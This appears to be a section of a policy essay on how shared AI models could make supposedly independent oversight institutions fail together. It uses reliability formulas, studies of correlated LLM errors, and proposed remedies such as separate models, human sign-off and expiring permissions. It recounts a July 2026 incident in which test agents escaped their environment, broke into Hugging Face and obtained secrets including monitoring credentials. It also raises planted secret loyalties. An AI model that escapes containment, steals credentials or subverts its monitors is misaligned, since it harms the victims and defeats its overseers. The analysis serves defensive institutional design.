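The laboratory's agents might write the evidence that Heron is safe, and the licensing body's agents might assess it. Other agents would review requests for the custodian's key and watch the supplier's machines. If they all ran on Heron's predecessor, the same model would both write the evidence and assess it. American commanders needed a formal agreement to become the civilian agency's custodians in 1956, but the four institutions could end up with the same agents simply because each bought the best product.

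*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further and treats the most advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses, that needs its own checks and balances. On this view, the systems are actors because they now make consequential decisions, not because they are persons. The delegation argument doesn't depend on AI being an actor, since three editors who use the same spell-checker will miss the same misspelling even though the spell-checker has no goals.

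### Checks that need independent judgement

Earlier cases support the premise that the interests on each side of a boundary have to differ. The Atomic Energy Commission's safety staff had little power over what happened to bad news because their superiors wanted reactors built, and Microsoft sided with OpenAI's chief executive against the board that had dismissed him.

Some checks don't depend on anyone's judgement. A hardware limit on outgoing data slows a thief down whatever the custodian's agents conclude about the traffic, and a switch that cuts the power stops any model. Agents that work on both sides threaten these physical limits only if an agent can change the settings. They are a much greater threat to a licensing decision, which consists almost entirely of judging evidence.

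Human institutions are not fully independent of each other either, since a laboratory's supervisors may be its former employees. The question is therefore whether agents make institutions more alike than they already are.

### Why every institution will delegate

The strongest pressure to delegate is the amount of material. When the model-hosting company Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July 2026, it had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. A person spending one minute on each would need about 283 hours, or seven working weeks, to read them. AI agents did the analysis in hours, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A licensing body with a few dozen specialists would have far more to read, from laboratories whose own agents can produce documents continuously.

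An institution could sensibly have agents do the reading and people make the decisions, but an official who sees only an agent's summary can't tell what the summary leaves out. Officials who approve the work of thousands of agents could easily lose practical control, as the Atomic Energy Commission's few custodians did once the military was doing the daily work.

### One supplier in many institutions

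OpenAI's models already work inside institutions that might have to check one another. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* announced in February 2026 that a custom version of ChatGPT would join the Pentagon's AI platform, which serves about three million staff. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that the newer GPT-5.6 models were available for government work through a version of ChatGPT with federal security authorisation. OpenAI also uses its models in its own research and offers them to other companies in the industry to defend against hackers.

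In August 2025 Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, began running OpenAI models on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network, for research on the nuclear stockpile, as Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* reports. Researchers have been using the machine to study how plutonium ages. NNSA, the agency responsible for the weapons, said the partnership with OpenAI would help Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes Venado as a shared resource for all three.

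Los Alamos and Livermore check each other's work. If scientists at both asked the same model whether an ageing component was still reliable, they could both make the same mistake and take their agreement as confirmation. There is no evidence that this has happened, and both laboratories have experiments and older software to check the answers against.

The Pentagon's platform offers other companies' models as well as OpenAI's, so the government does not depend on OpenAI alone. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records of the military's close ties with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. But the Pentagon has narrowed its choice by excluding Claude, and an agency that can use several models may still use one for nearly everything.

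Sharing a model also differs from sharing access. Los Alamos's classified network should protect the laboratory from someone who steals a ChatGPT password, but it would not protect against a flaw that entered the model during training, because every copy has that flaw.

### What a common cause does to three checks

A **common-cause failure** is one fault that disables several safeguards at once because they share a component. The cable fire at Browns Ferry was nearly one, because it threatened both a reactor's safety equipment and the backups.

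Reliability engineers have a simple way to estimate the effect. Suppose there are n checks, each of which misses a dangerous fault with probability p, and a share b of those misses has a cause common to all the checks. The probability P that every check misses the fault is roughly:

P = bp + ((1 − b)p)ⁿ

The first part, bp, is the chance of a shared miss. The rest is the chance that all n checks miss the fault for separate reasons. With three checks that each miss one fault in ten, and no common cause, P is 0.1³, or 0.001. If 30% of the misses have a common cause, the result is:

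P = 0.3 × 0.1 + (0.7 × 0.1)³ = 0.03 + 0.000343 ≈ 0.030

The danger now gets through about thirty times as often, although each institution is exactly as good at its job as before.

| Share of misses with a common cause (b) | All of three checks miss | All of ten checks miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.01 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 33 | 1 in 33 |

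When b is 0.3, seven extra institutions barely lower P, because P can't fall below bp. Better checking still helps, because halving p also halves the shared misses. One checker that missed 3% of faults would do as well as three that each missed 10% and shared 30% of their misses. A single checker is still a poor choice, because an attacker would have only one institution to corrupt.

The formula is crude because it assumes that a common cause defeats every check, when it might defeat only two of three. Nobody has measured b for institutions that oversee AI, though several studies have measured how often different models make the same mistakes.

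### How often different models are wrong together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes grew more similar as the models became more capable. An institution may therefore have to compromise between using the best model and using one that makes different mistakes.

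Shared errors make a panel of models much weaker than it looks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula turns this into the number of independent votes that would carry as much information:

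9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas nine judges with independent errors would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli's figure for human annotators on the same task was 5.8 effective votes, so people also shared errors, but less than the models did. This comparison somewhat favors people, because the majority view of 100 human annotators defined the right answer.

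A test of 15 models on Colombian law had a similar result. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Comparing models two at a time can also understate the risk that a large group of them will all fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as expected from the correlations between pairs. With so few shared failures, a few badly marked problems would change that ratio a lot.

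Forecasting may be closer to a regulator's work, because nobody knows the answer at the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared 568 forecasts from each of three companies' models and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Estimating b from these figures is easier with data on pairs of models checking the same claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) collected such data for 15 models with public weights in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. For each model, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether a claim was true. They then counted how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim. The error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families.

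If each checker misses one fault in ten, those correlations correspond to values of b of about 0.39 and 0.28. The figure of 0.3 in the worked example is therefore realistic for honest mistakes on questions like these. Putting both values into the formula for three checks gives:

- Same family: P ≈ 0.039
- Different families: P ≈ 0.029
- Fully independent: P = 0.001

Using different families removes about a quarter of the danger and leaves P almost thirty times as high as independence would.

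These studies used questions with short answers, mostly on subjects where models had plenty of training data. Weighing a laboratory's safety evidence is a different task, and Gorbett and colleagues suggest that models' errors may be more closely related when one model judges another's writing. None of the studies covers deliberate deception. If a developer or intruder had planted a secret loyalty in the model that all the institutions used, every copy might ignore the same evidence, and b could be close to 1.

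### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into other systems, including Hugging Face's. The two companies' response is the best evidence so far of how separate organisations perform when agents cross the boundary between them. Most of the dates below come from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

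| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees early signs of unauthorised activity | |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide that the test can continue | |
| 11–13 July | Does not know about the intrusion | The intrusion peaks |
| 16 July | | Announces that it has detected and contained an intrusion by an unknown party |
| 17 July | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data | |
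| 19 July | An internal alert starts an investigation | |
| 20 July | Asks for help in revoking stolen credentials, and realises that its own agents were responsible | Replies that it has already revoked them |
| 21 July | Accepts responsibility publicly | |

Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that an exchange on 20 July connected the two investigations. By then Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's confirmation came roughly ten days after the intrusion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

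The agents also reached a Modal Labs customer and accounts on other services. Inside OpenAI, they obtained 956 stored secrets, including credentials for one of its security monitoring tools. A monitor that depends on the same systems as the agents it watches can fail along with them, which is a common-cause failure arising from shared access.

The episode supports separation in one important way. Hugging Face, the outside organisation, detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems before OpenAI, which was running the agents, knew about it. Hugging Face had its own staff and records, a strong interest in protecting its servers, and a model that OpenAI did not control. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model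 with public weights, which it ran on its own machines.

The refusals also show that several institutions relying on shared commercial models could all lose the models' help in the same emergency, even if none of the models made a factual error.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 for the later analysis and has not named the model that helped raise the alarm, so GLM-5.2 should not be credited with the detection. Having separate records and a separate interest may have mattered more than having a separate model.

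Less encouragingly, Hugging Face could not stop the test, although it could shut the intruder out of its own servers. OpenAI could have stopped it on 27 June, but its staff looked at the alert and decided not to. Activity inside OpenAI's own systems continued until at least 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI later deactivated the unreleased model that had led the intrusion and restricted access to it (OpenAI, 2026).

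Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because it was a victim. No institution with a duty to monitor OpenAI's tests raised the alarm, and the victim of a laboratory's next accident might have worse security. The US government's release process did not help because it covered only launches. The government cleared GPT-5.6 for general release on 8 July, the day the main phase of the intrusion began, and a version of GPT-5.6 took part in that intrusion.

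In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that when agents work across organisations, some failures are beyond any single organisation's control. The July break-in fits this description. A law that divided AI among several institutions would need to let the institution that detects a problem order an immediate pause at the one that can stop it, and find out within hours whose agents are involved.

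The later investigation was also limited, because OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour only from 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warnings of May and June. Alabama's attorney general has since issued a subpoena, and OpenAI can't choose the dates it covers. One of the investigators, quoted in Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026), thought the difficulty of overseeing agents was growing faster than AI's ability to help.

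OpenAI has since brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller use of its models. This should solve the problem of refusals. But if Hugging Face came to rely on those models instead of its own, it would lose some of the independence that helped it in July.

### Finding out who shares what

Any remedy has to start with a record of which model and version each institution uses and what its agents can access. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, recommends recording where agents' models come from to help identify correlated errors. Such a register would cost very little, but it would be useful to an attacker, so the full version might have to stay confidential.

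Institutions could then measure b by planting faults. Suppose an inspector hides 200 faults in test evidence, and two institutions' agents each miss 20 of them. If the agents' errors were independent, both would miss about two of the same faults. If both missed the same eight, they would have a large common weakness. The test covers only the faults people think of planting, and a model that recognised the test might behave differently in real work.

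Gorbett and colleagues offer a check for shared errors that doesn't require known answers. For example, if two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger, they must have shared an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers. It missed the rest because the models were wrong consistently, which the method can't distinguish from correct agreement. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) therefore advises overseers to treat unanimous agreement on a new or ambiguous question as a possible warning sign.

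### Different models in each institution

Törnberg suggests choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each reviewer's opinion before it sees the others. This is worth doing, but it helps only a little with honest mistakes. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, both models accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time in same-family pairs and 8.9% of the time in mixed pairs. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an institution would learn more from testing a particular pair than from checking who made the models.

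The cost is that the different model may be a worse one. For two checkers that miss faults with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two AI checkers from the same model family each miss 10% of faults, and their misses have a correlation of 0.36. Then 4.2% of faults get past both. If a regulator replaces one checker with a model from another family that misses 15% of faults, and the correlation falls to 0.26, 4.3% of faults get past both, so the replacement doesn't improve detection.

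Using models from different makers helps much more against a secret loyalty, a sabotaged update or a company that suddenly withdraws its service, because a rival's model is unlikely to have the same problem. In *AI in Government*, prue (2025) argues that governments should buy AI from several companies, and cites as a precedent the Pentagon's requirement, from the 1960s to the 1980s, that at least two factories be able to make its critical chips. That policy protected supplies, but it would not have caught a design error if both factories built the same design. Models trained on much the same text have a similar weakness. Regulators also have very few frontier developers to choose from, and an American regulator would probably hesitate to rely on a Chinese model, as Hugging Face did.

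### People who hold the important powers

Human judgement is the check most obviously different from an AI agent's. Törnberg would have people set the goals and the acceptable risks while agents choose how to do the work. In a divided system, people could also reserve for themselves a few actions that are hard to reverse, such as unlocking weights, copying them to a new site, approving a release and restarting a model after a suspension.

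Human approval takes time and adds salaries. People can decide a few dozen such requests a month, but they can't approve every action of thousands of agents, and a long queue would tempt them to approve without reading. They should therefore see some randomly chosen raw evidence as well as the agents' summary. People can also make the wrong decision, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June when they had the alert and the power to stop. A second person at another institution, with the same alert and power, might have decided differently.

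### Permissions that expire

An agent could receive access to one system for one task and lose it after a set time unless a person renewed it. This deals with shared access more than shared errors. A stolen credential would stop working when the access expired, and agents would not accumulate permissions at every institution they had helped.

Permissions that expire interrupt long jobs and need frequent renewal. Staff would want to automate the renewals, and if another agent approves them, the permissions in effect never end. A safeguard can officially remain in place after people have stopped using it, as happened when the crews left their missile codes at eight zeros. Expiry can also be too slow. According to Willison, the intruder had administrator control of several groups of Hugging Face's machines in under 13 hours, so access that expired after a day would have lasted too long. An institution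 would also need to be able to cancel permissions immediately.

### No updates controlled by the maker

A developer that can change the model its regulator uses can also change the regulator's judgement, deliberately or by accident. The Pentagon had a similar fear about Claude. Each institution that checks developers could run a fixed copy of the model on computers it controls, test any update itself and decide when to install it, so that a bad update would not reach every institution on the same day.

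An institution that runs its own fixed copy of a model needs computers, engineers and, unless the weights are public, a developer willing to hand over a copy. Every extra copy is also another target for theft of the weights. A fixed model keeps any flaw it had on delivery and soon falls behind newer models, which matters if it has to check their work. Institutions could reduce this lag by installing updates, staggered a few weeks apart so that the first to install one could warn the others of problems. They would need an exception for urgent security fixes, and someone other than the developer would have to decide which fixes are urgent.
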